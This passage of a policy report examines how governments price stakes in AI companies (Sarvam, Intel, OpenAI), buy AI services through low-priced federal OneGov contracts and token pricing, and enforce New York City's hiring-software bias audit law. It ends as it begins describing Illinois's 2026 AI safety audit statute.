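A government can price the chips from figures that TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* attributes to the IndiaAI website. Sarvam was to have 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months at a total cost of ₹246.71 crore, of which the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore. (A crore is 10 million.) Six months is about 4,380 hours, so the allocation comes to 17.9 million chip-hours at about ₹138 each. The subsidy covers ₹55 of that, and Sarvam pays the remaining ₹83 or so.

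Reports differ on the subsidy rate. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* cites unnamed sources who say the government pays all compute costs for companies building foundation models and 40% for other AI work. TICE News repeats the 100% claim, but the rupee figures in the same article contradict it. A government briefing, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), mentions support for up to 25% of compute costs through a mix of grants and equity.

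For Sarvam, 40% is the best supported figure. ₹98.68 crore is exactly 40% of ₹246.71 crore, and both Raj and Free Press Journal give 40% as the limit of the subsidy. That figure is also consistent with the government's statement that users pay less than ₹100 an hour. The 25% figure appears in a general description of the programme and doesn't match Sarvam's numbers. The 100% figure could still be right if the government paid 40% as a subsidy and advanced the remaining 60% in return for the debentures, but only the debenture agreement could confirm that.

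The answer determines how large a stake the government should expect. The table assumes an exchange rate of ₹90 to the dollar and conversion at the full $1.5 billion valuation.

| What the government counts as its contribution | Amount | Stake it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidy | ₹98.68 crore | 0.7% |
| The other 60% of the cost | ₹148.03 crore | 1.1% |
| The full cost | ₹246.71 crore | 1.8% |
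| Sarvam's saving, if it would otherwise have paid ₹200 per chip-hour | About ₹211 crore | 1.6% |

Exchange rates between ₹85 and ₹95 change these stakes by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The last row uses the Press Information Bureau's statement that chips cost more than ₹200 an hour on the world market. India had negotiated a low price before the subsidy, so the support may have been worth more to Sarvam than the subsidy cost the government.

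At the price new investors paid, the subsidy would buy less than the reported 1–2%. It would buy 1% if the debentures converted at a discount of about 27%. Convertible loans often carry some discount because the lender invested earlier and at greater risk. The Hindustan Times estimate of 1% is also close to what the other 60% of the cost would buy. An outsider can't tell which explanation is correct, but an accountant with the debenture agreement could find out in an afternoon.

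The agreement would also show whether the government was compensated for the risk it took by committing the chips before investors had valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. If the company had been worth $500 million then, a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore would have bought 2.2% of it. Officials who wait for a later price avoid a bad guess, but they give up most of the gain from committing early unless the contract includes a discount.

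### Intel and the value of a listed price

The United States bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. Intel's shares trade on a stock exchange and its accounts are public and audited, so anyone could check the deal that day. According to Intel's announcement, the government paid $20.47 a share. The shares had just closed at $24.80, so the stake had a market value of about $10.7 billion.

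The discount may be better or worse for taxpayers than it looks, depending on whether Intel would have received the money anyway. The share price doesn't show which is true. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) explains that $5.7 billion came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. If Intel would have received the money anyway, the government got the shares for almost nothing. If Intel might have failed to meet the conditions of the grants, the government gave up its chance to keep the money.

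A listed price does let the public follow a stake's value after the deal. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reported in October 2026 that the Intel stake had peaked at $61 billion, then fallen to roughly $41 billion after a few weeks of heavy selling. A private company could lose a third of its value as quickly and keep its old valuation until it next needed to raise money. The large gain on Intel doesn't show that officials are good at pricing shares, because the price they set in August 2025 was close to the market's.

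The federal government also holds stakes in private companies that have no published daily price, including the magnet maker Vulcan Elements. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that it is unclear how the government will measure and track its holdings. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer." A stake in OpenAI could be larger than all the others combined and, until the company lists its shares, harder to value than the stake in Intel.

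### What hired valuers found in 2009

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury bought preferred shares in banks and warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said the purchases were at or near par, meaning that the government received about $100 of securities for every $100 it paid. The Congressional Oversight Panel, a small body Congress had created to supervise the rescue, hired the valuation firm Duff & Phelps to check his claim.

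The valuers examined the ten largest purchases. In its February 2009 report, *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions*, the Panel concluded that the Treasury had received securities worth about $66 for each $100 it spent. The Panel extended the results to the smaller purchases and estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion in 2008 for securities worth $176 billion, an overpayment of $78 billion.

Private deals from the same months provided similar evidence. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had bought preferred shares in Goldman Sachs that paid a yearly dividend of 10%, while the Treasury's shares in Goldman paid 5% for the first five years.

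The Treasury had a reason to offer easy terms. It gave strong and weak banks much the same deal so that accepting the money would not mark a bank as close to failure, and terms that were fair for a strong bank were inevitably too generous for a weak one. The government later made a profit on the bank programmes as a whole, which is consistent with the Panel's finding about what the securities were worth on the day the Treasury bought them. An investor who accepts a serious risk of loss should be paid for it even if the loss never comes. The overpayment was in effect a subsidy to the banks, and Congress learned its size only because someone outside the Treasury had paid for a valuation.

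This is the best precedent for a government with no valuers of its own, because the Panel got a usable verdict by hiring a firm for one job. But the firm had information that it would lack with OpenAI. The Treasury had published the terms of its purchases, and the banks had listed shares and traded debt from which the firm could judge how risky they were. Anyone valuing OpenAI would need confidential access to its accounts and contracts, which the government could make a condition of accepting the shares.

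### Owning a company and regulating it

A government that owns shares in an AI company gains when the company grows, including when it grows because officials have been lenient. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and concludes that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. Speaking to CBS News, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

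Suppose the US government held 5% of OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, and a regulator was considering delaying a dangerous model. If the delay would cut the company's value by 10%, the government's stake would lose $6.25 billion on paper. That is more than 600 times the yearly budget of the American centre that tests AI models. The officials who set the regulator's budget could take the shares into account even if the regulator never did.

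The government has already made a decision in which this conflict would have arisen. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models to comply with a government export control directive, and about the start of July it said it had clearance to restore them. If the government had held a stake in Anthropic, it would have been restricting its own investment; if it had held a stake only in OpenAI, it would have been restricting OpenAI's main competitor, and Anthropic would have had good reason to suspect the motive even if the safety concern was real. Altman's proposal for equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce favouritism among them, but it would give the government a reason to protect them from smaller rivals and to regulate the whole industry less strictly.

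The government already shares in every company's success through taxes, so a stake in OpenAI would strengthen an existing incentive instead of creating one. The 21% federal tax on corporate profits is a much larger claim on a profitable OpenAI than 5% of its shares. But the government taxes all companies, so it loses little if a customer moves from one American developer to another. Politicians are also more tempted to measure success by the government's shares than by its tax revenue. According to Avcioglu, Trump said in May that he should have asked for a larger stake in Intel.

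Supporters of public stakes can reply that non-voting shares would limit the conflict. The Intel deal is a partial example. The government has no board seat and, according to Intel, agreed to vote with the board on most matters. S. 4825, by contrast, would give the government voting rights and seats on company boards.

Giving up votes helps prevent politicians from using the government's shares to choose a company's customers or managers. The government still has a financial conflict of interest, because a non-voting share loses as much value as a voting one when a regulator delays a product. Giving up votes can also limit what the government learns about the company, when it already knows too little. Board members see a company's accounts and hear about its problems, while a small shareholder without votes may learn only what the company chooses to send. A government that accepts non-voting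 shares should therefore negotiate for annual audited accounts and notice of any new class of shares that would rank ahead of its own.

Separating the people who manage the shares from those who regulate the company would do more to address the government's financial interest. An independent fund with no say over regulation could hold the shares and sell them under a published rule, and the regulator could have a budget that doesn't depend on the fund's returns. Few of the recent American deals seem to have anything like this. SAN notes that the Intel and MP Materials deals include no exit strategy.

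India's government also decides which developers receive subsidised chips, so if it becomes a shareholder in Sarvam alone, each later allocation will affect the value of its own shares. By mid-2025 the government had selected three other start-ups to build foundation models, Soket AI Labs, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai, according to Inc42. Kumar Rajagopalan, an executive at the staffing and technology company Dexian, told Raj that India should take such stakes only for strategic national reasons and under clear, fair and transparent policies. Publishing the debenture agreement would be a simple first step, since the other three companies could then see Sarvam's terms and ask for the same.

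## Pricing AI services: the US government's one-dollar contracts

Governments buy AI services far more often than they buy shares in AI companies. Services should be easier to price than shares, because the company sells them to other customers. In August 2025 OpenAI offered every US federal agency its main business product for one dollar. Officials could learn almost nothing from that price about what the service was worth or what it would cost them later.

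### The offers

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other federal agencies. In April 2025 it launched OneGov, a programme to bargain once for all of them. Agencies had negotiated separately for decades and often paid different prices for identical software, as FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* explains.

GSA (2025) announced that each participating agency would pay OpenAI $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. The agreement also included training and 60 days' unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. Six days later, Anthropic offered its Claude products and technical support for $1 per agency for up to a year, an offer also open to Congress and the courts (GSA, 2025). In September, xAI undercut both companies with a price of 42 cents, and GSA (2025) said its agreement had the lowest price and longest duration to date.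 The later terms in the table come from GSA's price list, *Buy SI*, whose title uses "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

| Company and product | First OneGov price | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
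| xAI, Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |

The procurement lawyer Michael Garland writes in *The coming AI reckoning* (2026) that the cheap offers covered the companies' own chat screens but generally not the application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's software send requests to a model. An agency needs the API to build a system that can switch between companies.

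By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. In September GSA put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion. GSA didn't explain the calculation in its announcement, but a rough check is possible. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, subscriptions for 3.5 million employees would have cost $669 million, less than half the claimed saving. GSA may have reached the higher figure by counting several products for the same employee. Even $669 million would be a real saving only if agencies would otherwise have bought a subscription for everyone, and GSA officials told GAO they didn't expect most employees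 to use such tools extensively.

### What happened when the first terms ended

On 1 October 2026, a 27-month agreement replaced OpenAI's one-dollar offer. Agencies now pay for each token they use (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). They get a 50% discount, with no access fee or minimum order. Anthropic extended its old offer by a month, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, which gives the price as $1 per user, although GSA had announced $1 per agency. Anthropic then moved to token pricing too. Its new terms include the API, as MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* reports, so they remove part of Garland's objection.

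An agency with a percentage discount still pays more when the company raises its list price. If the company doubles that price for its next model, an agency with 50% off will pay what private customers paid for the last one. A GSA official warned in August that OneGov prices would "eventually increase". In November, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said he expected federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as the introductory deals ended, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

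### How American officials test a price

A US contracting officer must normally decide that a price is fair and reasonable before accepting it. In price analysis, the officer compares the offer with other prices, such as competing bids, published price lists or what the government paid last time. In cost analysis, the officer examines what the seller will spend on labour, materials and overheads, and adds a reasonable profit.

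Cost analysis would be difficult for an AI model even if the government could see the company's accounts. An accountant can measure the chips and electricity used to serve customers, but the company has also paid to train the model and must recover that money from all its customers. Suppose training cost $1 billion. If the model processes 100 trillion tokens before the company retires it, training adds $10 to the cost of each million tokens. If it processes ten times as many, training adds $1. Much of the estimated cost therefore depends on the company's forecast of its own sales.

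Congress passed a law in 1962, now called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act, to give officials reliable figures for negotiating prices. On a large negotiated contract, the seller must disclose the facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the price significantly, and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If they are not, the government can recover the resulting overcharge. The general threshold for this requirement rose from $2 million to $2.5 million in October 2025, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 raised it to $10 million for defence contracts signed after 30 June 2026.

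A dollar contract is far below any of these thresholds, but the law usually wouldn't apply to a large contract for tokens either, because it exempts commercial products and services. Broadly, these are things that companies sell on the open market and private customers ordinarily buy, such as the ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions that businesses use. Minor changes for government use don't remove the exemption, and it covers more purchases now that presidential orders from 2025 tell agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable. A model built to order for an army might not qualify, but the Pentagon can use "other transaction agreements", which generally fall outside the federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed these agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

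The exemption is based on the idea that private customers have already bargained the price down. That works well for office chairs, but less well when investors are covering an AI company's losses, because the market price may be too low to last. The officer can still ask for uncertified information, including what other customers pay, which a generalist can use well.

### Why one dollar passes every test

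These procedures mainly protect the government from paying too much, so an officer who compares $1 with $191 per user will find nothing wrong. Federal purchasing rules also cover the opposite danger, "buying-in", in which a seller bids below cost and plans to recover the loss through later changes or follow-on contracts. The rules have not banned the practice, but they have directed officers to stop the seller from recovering the loss, for example by agreeing the prices of later years at the start. The one-year dollar offers included no public price for the second year.

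A company may also set a low first price for innocent reasons, such as letting officials try a product they don't yet understand. GSA says agencies wanted that chance. The danger depends on how much the agency would have to spend to switch suppliers. If moving to an equally good competitor would cost $3 million and the next contract lasts three years, the current supplier can charge up to $1 million a year more than the competitor before switching saves the agency money.

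Garland writes that documents and chat records move easily between companies, but much of what an agency builds on top of them doesn't. A model adapted on one company's platform won't run on another's, and neither will AI agents configured with that platform's tools. If the agency has kept its instructions, training examples and source documents, it can use them to rebuild on another platform, so Garland is too pessimistic in thinking that it leaves behind everything it has built. Rebuilding still takes time and scarce specialists.

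Garland cites the Department of Veterans Affairs as a warning. In April 2025, it signed a contract for Microsoft software worth $4.65 billion, or $930 million a year. To show whether Microsoft overcharged, the department would need a realistic offer from a competitor, which is harder to get after decades with the same supplier. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief whose company sold a rival AI platform, protested to GAO that the OneGov offers were designed to lock agencies in. GAO dismissed the protests in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on that argument.

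An agency may also have to change vendors for reasons other than price. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop limits on military and surveillance uses, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The dispute was still in the courts when GSA signed its new agreement with Anthropic in October. An agency that had built a service on Claude alone would have needed a replacement in February.

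### What a completed task costs

Since agencies now pay by the token, officials may be tempted to choose the model with the lowest price per token. That can lead them to the more expensive one. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same work, partly because many write out long reasoning before they answer, and some fail more often. The buyer needs the cost of a completed task:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

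| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task | $0.20 | about $0.17 |

Model B is still the cheaper choice, even though it costs five times as much per token. The formula assumes that the agency retries until it succeeds and that recognising a failure costs nothing. In practice, an employee usually has to check the answer. If each check takes five minutes at $48 an hour, it adds $4 to every attempt. A completed task then costs $8.20 with model A and about $4.60 with model B, and the token price has little effect on the total.

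The result also depends on the success rate, which varies with the work. If model A succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the two models would cost the same before checking. A benefits office can't learn from a published benchmark which rate to expect on its own claims, so it needs enough test tasks of its own to measure the rate. With 100 tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to choose between the models. With 400 tasks, the margin is about five points.

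Token pricing also makes the yearly bill hard to predict. Suppose 1,000 employees each complete ten tasks a day with model B, 250 days a year, at a 50% discount. The agency pays about $208,000, compared with $191,000 for subscriptions at the old price. If 50 of those employees each set up an automated agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day, the bill rises by more than $1 million. The analyst firm Forrester has warned about such power users, and its competitor Gartner complains that suppliers don't show clearly how they count and bill tokens, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

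Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. At that pace, waiting four or five months would save as much as a 50% discount. Yet GSA officials told GAO that new versions of leading models often cost much more than the old ones, and Thomas says that private companies have begun to cap their employees' daily tokens. Customers can spend more even as a given level of performance gets cheaper, because they move to newer models and give them longer tasks. An agency benefits from falling prices only if it is free to move to a cheaper supplier and willing to keep using a model that is good enough.

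### What the audit offices found

GAO's April 2026 report is the most detailed study of how officials buy AI. GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and early 2025, and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. Besides the shortage of experts and the unclear costs, all five reported trouble defining what they wanted and testing systems. They agreed partly because GAO selected problems that most of them had raised and then checked those problems with the rest. The sample isn't representative. GAO chose some agencies because their AI buying was relatively mature, so agencies outside the sample may be doing worse.

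A company proposed to charge the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software. The Army refused because the total for the planned fleet would have been more than $500 million a year, which officials could calculate without understanding the software. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials working on benefits struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical experts. The department also dropped a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify its price. It recorded no lessons from that decision, although it had other purchases under way for the same purpose. None of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons, but all four accepted GAO's recommendation that they should.

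The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) covers Britain's digital purchasing in general, drawing on the office's earlier reports and interviews with senior officials and suppliers. The government had about 6,000 commercial staff, of whom 15 managed relations with its 19 most important digital suppliers. It spent at least £14 billion a year on technology but couldn't give a more exact figure. In five large programmes, costs had risen by more than £3 billion, at least 26% above the original forecasts. Purchasing teams sometimes deleted technical requirements to save money. They also often made decisions without the government's own digital specialists, which suggests that a government with few experts can still fail to use them.

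The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) finds that promised productivity gains have not yet produced large financial savings in government or business, because a few minutes saved on scattered tasks rarely free a useful block of time. An agency that values an AI service by multiplying salaries by the minutes saved will overestimate what it should pay.

### What a buyer without engineers can do

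The buyer can start with a paid competition. Officials on Maven, the Pentagon programme that analyses aerial and satellite images, gave several companies small contracts and compared their systems before committing to a larger purchase. A benefits office could do the same with 400 closed cases whose correct outcomes it already knows. Caseworkers would mark the answers without knowing which model produced them, and the office would divide each company's total bill by its number of correct answers. The office should decide in advance what result would end the trial. The trial would take staff time but require no new hires.

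The companies must not see the test cases beforehand. In its 2025 guidance on buying AI, the White House budget office says suppliers should have no access to the data an agency uses for independent testing, and that the data should resemble real use as closely as possible. Agencies with similar work could share a secret set of test cases and replace part of it each year, so a small agency wouldn't have to build its own.

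Including an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would give the buyer another price to compare. If a hosting company can run such a model well enough for $0.10 per completed task, an agency paying $0.17 knows it is paying $0.07 extra. Thomas also suggests these models as a cheaper alternative, though he notes that foreign developers make many of them, which restricts federal use.

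The contract should let the agency, or an accountant it hires, compare the bill with a record of the tokens each task used. It should also require the supplier to announce any change of model early enough for the agency to rerun its test. When the contract ends, the agency needs the right to take its data, instructions and training examples in a form that a competitor can use, and to continued service at the old price while it moves. The agency is in the best position to negotiate a limit on renewal prices before it depends on the product, when the company still wants the sale. The same federal guidance tells agencies to include terms against lock-in, but Garland notes that a contract clause GSA proposed in 2026 covers who owns the data, but not whether another company's system can use it.

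Justin Herman of Cognition, which sells AI software for programmers, recommends paying a fixed price for results, because contracts based only on consumption encourage more consumption. His company might gain from fixed-price contracts, but the argument is sound where officials can define a correct result, because the supplier then bears the cost of failed attempts and wasted tokens. If officials can't define a correct result, a fixed price gives the supplier a reason to deliver the cheapest answer that technically counts, and the agency would do better to pay by the token, with a monthly spending limit.

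## Audits the regulator cannot check: New York City's law on hiring software

A government that can't test software itself can order the companies that use it to hire someone who can. New York City has done this with hiring software since 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to have an outsider measure whether the software favours candidates of one sex or race, and to publish the results. In theory the regulator needs no engineers, but it missed most of the possible violations that state auditors later identified in the same companies' documents.

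### What the law requires

The law covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion, if it uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation. A program that reads CVs and suggests whom to interview can qualify even if a manager makes the final choice. Spam filters, spreadsheets and software that only transcribes interviews don't qualify.

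The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its rules. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. If the employer drops one interview and gives the score and the remaining interview 50% each, the law no longer applies, even though the score counts for more.

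An employer covered by the law needs a "bias audit" no more than a year old. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the software, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group.

Employers must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the software's use and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general statement on the employer's careers page is enough. Under the city's rules, employers need not provide an alternative selection process, so DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, overstates applicants' rights when it says they can opt out.

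The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used unaudited software every day for a year could owe up to $546,500.

### The impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects members of different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

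If an employer's software selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. If the software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The auditor does the calculation for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. In an example from the city's rules, the software selects 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%) and 215 of 412 white men (52.2%), which gives Black men a ratio of 0.81. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of discrimination.

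Local Law 144 has no pass mark. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software. The employer may still lose a discrimination case under other laws, but DCWP refers such claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software can predict who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group and be useless to the employer. A low ratio doesn't prove that the software is unfair, either. If it only checks whether applicants for a nursing job have a nursing licence, and a smaller share of the men have one, men will have a low ratio for a good reason. To learn whether the scores predict performance, someone would have to compare them with how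 well the people hired went on to do the job. The law doesn't require that comparison or any measurement of bias by age or disability.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In the city's example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the ratios, but must justify the exclusion and publish those groups' numbers.

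Several employers can share one audit by pooling their data, even if they hire for different jobs. This can hide bias. Suppose one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.6 for women at the first employer and 0.6 for men at the second. In the pooled data, the software selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so both sexes have a ratio of 1.

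The method for scores has a similar weakness. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, half of the women may score above the median without any of them getting an interview.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that, under the rules, auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They can calculate the required ratios from a spreadsheet of past applicants without examining the software. Brundage and colleagues would call this an evaluation of one property of a system, because nobody has to examine the company that uses it.

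DCWP has also not set requirements for the artificial test data an auditor may use when real data are scarce, or defined how much data is enough. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met while building software to help employers comply. They see limits in the city's method even though they work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that benefits from demand for these audits.

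### 391 employers and 18 audits

To measure compliance with the law soon after enforcement began in July 2023, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13 (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

The study doesn't show how many of the 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer without one might not use such software, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders can't distinguish those employers from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that it arises because companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

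Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have produced similar results across groups. But an employer that received a bad result could also have stopped using the software, or given the software's score less weight and concluded that it no longer had to publish anything. The posted audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

The study covers only the law's first months. It could not show whether DCWP, which can demand information from companies, was finding violations that students could not see from outside.

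### What the state's auditors found

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous city administration had provided no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints about the law and would continue to put education first.

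In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff repeated DCWP's own review of the bias audits that 32 companies had posted. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones. One company may account for several of these, and nobody had yet proved any of them, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

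The auditors also tested the city's complaint process by calling 311, its general hotline, about hiring software. The city misrouted 75% of these calls, which never reached DCWP, and the auditors criticised the complaint instructions on DCWP's website. So the small number of complaints that Mayuga reported was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

DCWP's lack of expertise explains only part of its poor results. It had a formal workbook for assessing possible violations but didn't use it. It also didn't consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about possible violations, although that office had advised it on the rules. British purchasing teams made a similar mistake when they left out the government's digital specialists. Some of the checks require no technical knowledge. For example, a clerk can see whether a summary is more than a year old, omits the source of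 the data or leaves out a group.

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train staff across its divisions and write down its procedures. It also said it would interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. This last promise could matter most because a demonstration, unlike a web page, can show how an employer uses a score.

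### Changes in 2026

DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Another law firm briefing, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the mayor has given DCWP more money and staff, and that the agency has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. The firm advises companies to list the hiring software they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine, in a speech in the autumn, emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies.

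The changes may address DCWP's shortage of skills, but they don't change who decides whether Local Law 144 applies. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such software affects employees. The POWER Act, which the mayor proposed in October, could provide a more direct remedy. It would let individuals and nonprofits sue over unfair, deceptive and other unlawful business practices, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). If the act covers violations of Local Law 144, applicants could ask a court to make an employer disclose how it uses its software, though they would still need some reason to suspect that employer.

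### Who is in a position to complain

The employer decides whether the law applies, and then the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor may work entirely from records the company supplies. DCWP has mostly waited for complaints, but the people best placed to complain, the applicants, have never seen the software.

DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the software and an explanation of the suspected violation. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software or a person read the application. An applicant who was given notice knows that the employer uses software, but that employer has obeyed part of the law. An employer that uses unaudited software and tells nobody is therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

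This weakens the penalties. Suppose an audit costs $20,000. An employer that cared only about money would skip it if the chance of even the full $546,500 fine were below about 4%. When applicants can't see the violation and most calls don't reach the right office, an employer might reasonably guess that its chance of a fine is lower than that.

### Bad wording or bad auditors?

Supporters of private auditing can argue that New York's law failed because of its wording, and that private auditors would have done well under a better law. They are largely right about the missing audits. The city could keep relying on private auditors but require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software, with an explanation of how it weighs any scores. A clerk could then list the employers that had filed neither, and the city could make a false statement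 a violation in itself.

But the wording can't explain why DCWP found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17, because both applied the same law to the same companies. With better wording, DCWP would have had more documents to check but would have checked them just as carelessly. DCWP's lack of expertise also partly explains the wording. The agency wrote the test that lets an employer escape the law by changing a weight, and Mayuga said it had to write its rules for a "novel" and "undefined" kind of audit in a field it didn't know.

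We can't tell from either explanation whether the private auditors did good work. Employers may have caused some of the 17 problems by posting the results incorrectly. A reader can use a published summary to check the auditor's arithmetic, but not whether the auditor received complete and accurate records. An auditor could have used false figures from an employer, and neither DCWP nor the Comptroller could have discovered this from the summary.

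The city could test the auditors without building a technical department. Each year it could choose 20 audits at random, obtain the underlying records and pay a university statistician to repeat the calculations. If one audit in ten were wrong, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one wrong audit. The employer could remove applicants' names from the records, because the calculations require only each applicant's group and result. To detect records that the employer had altered or left out, the statistician would also have to compare a sample with the original applications.

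## Private auditors under public rules: Illinois, California and the White House Accord

New York City made employers buy audits without deciding who was competent to sell them or how the city would check the results. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on private audits of AI developers and their systems, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors voluntarily. These schemes fill some of the gaps in New York's law, but all of them let a company choose and pay its own auditor. Before 2008, banks also chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings proved badly wrong.

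### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for large AI developers, and that Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year.

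The audit duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

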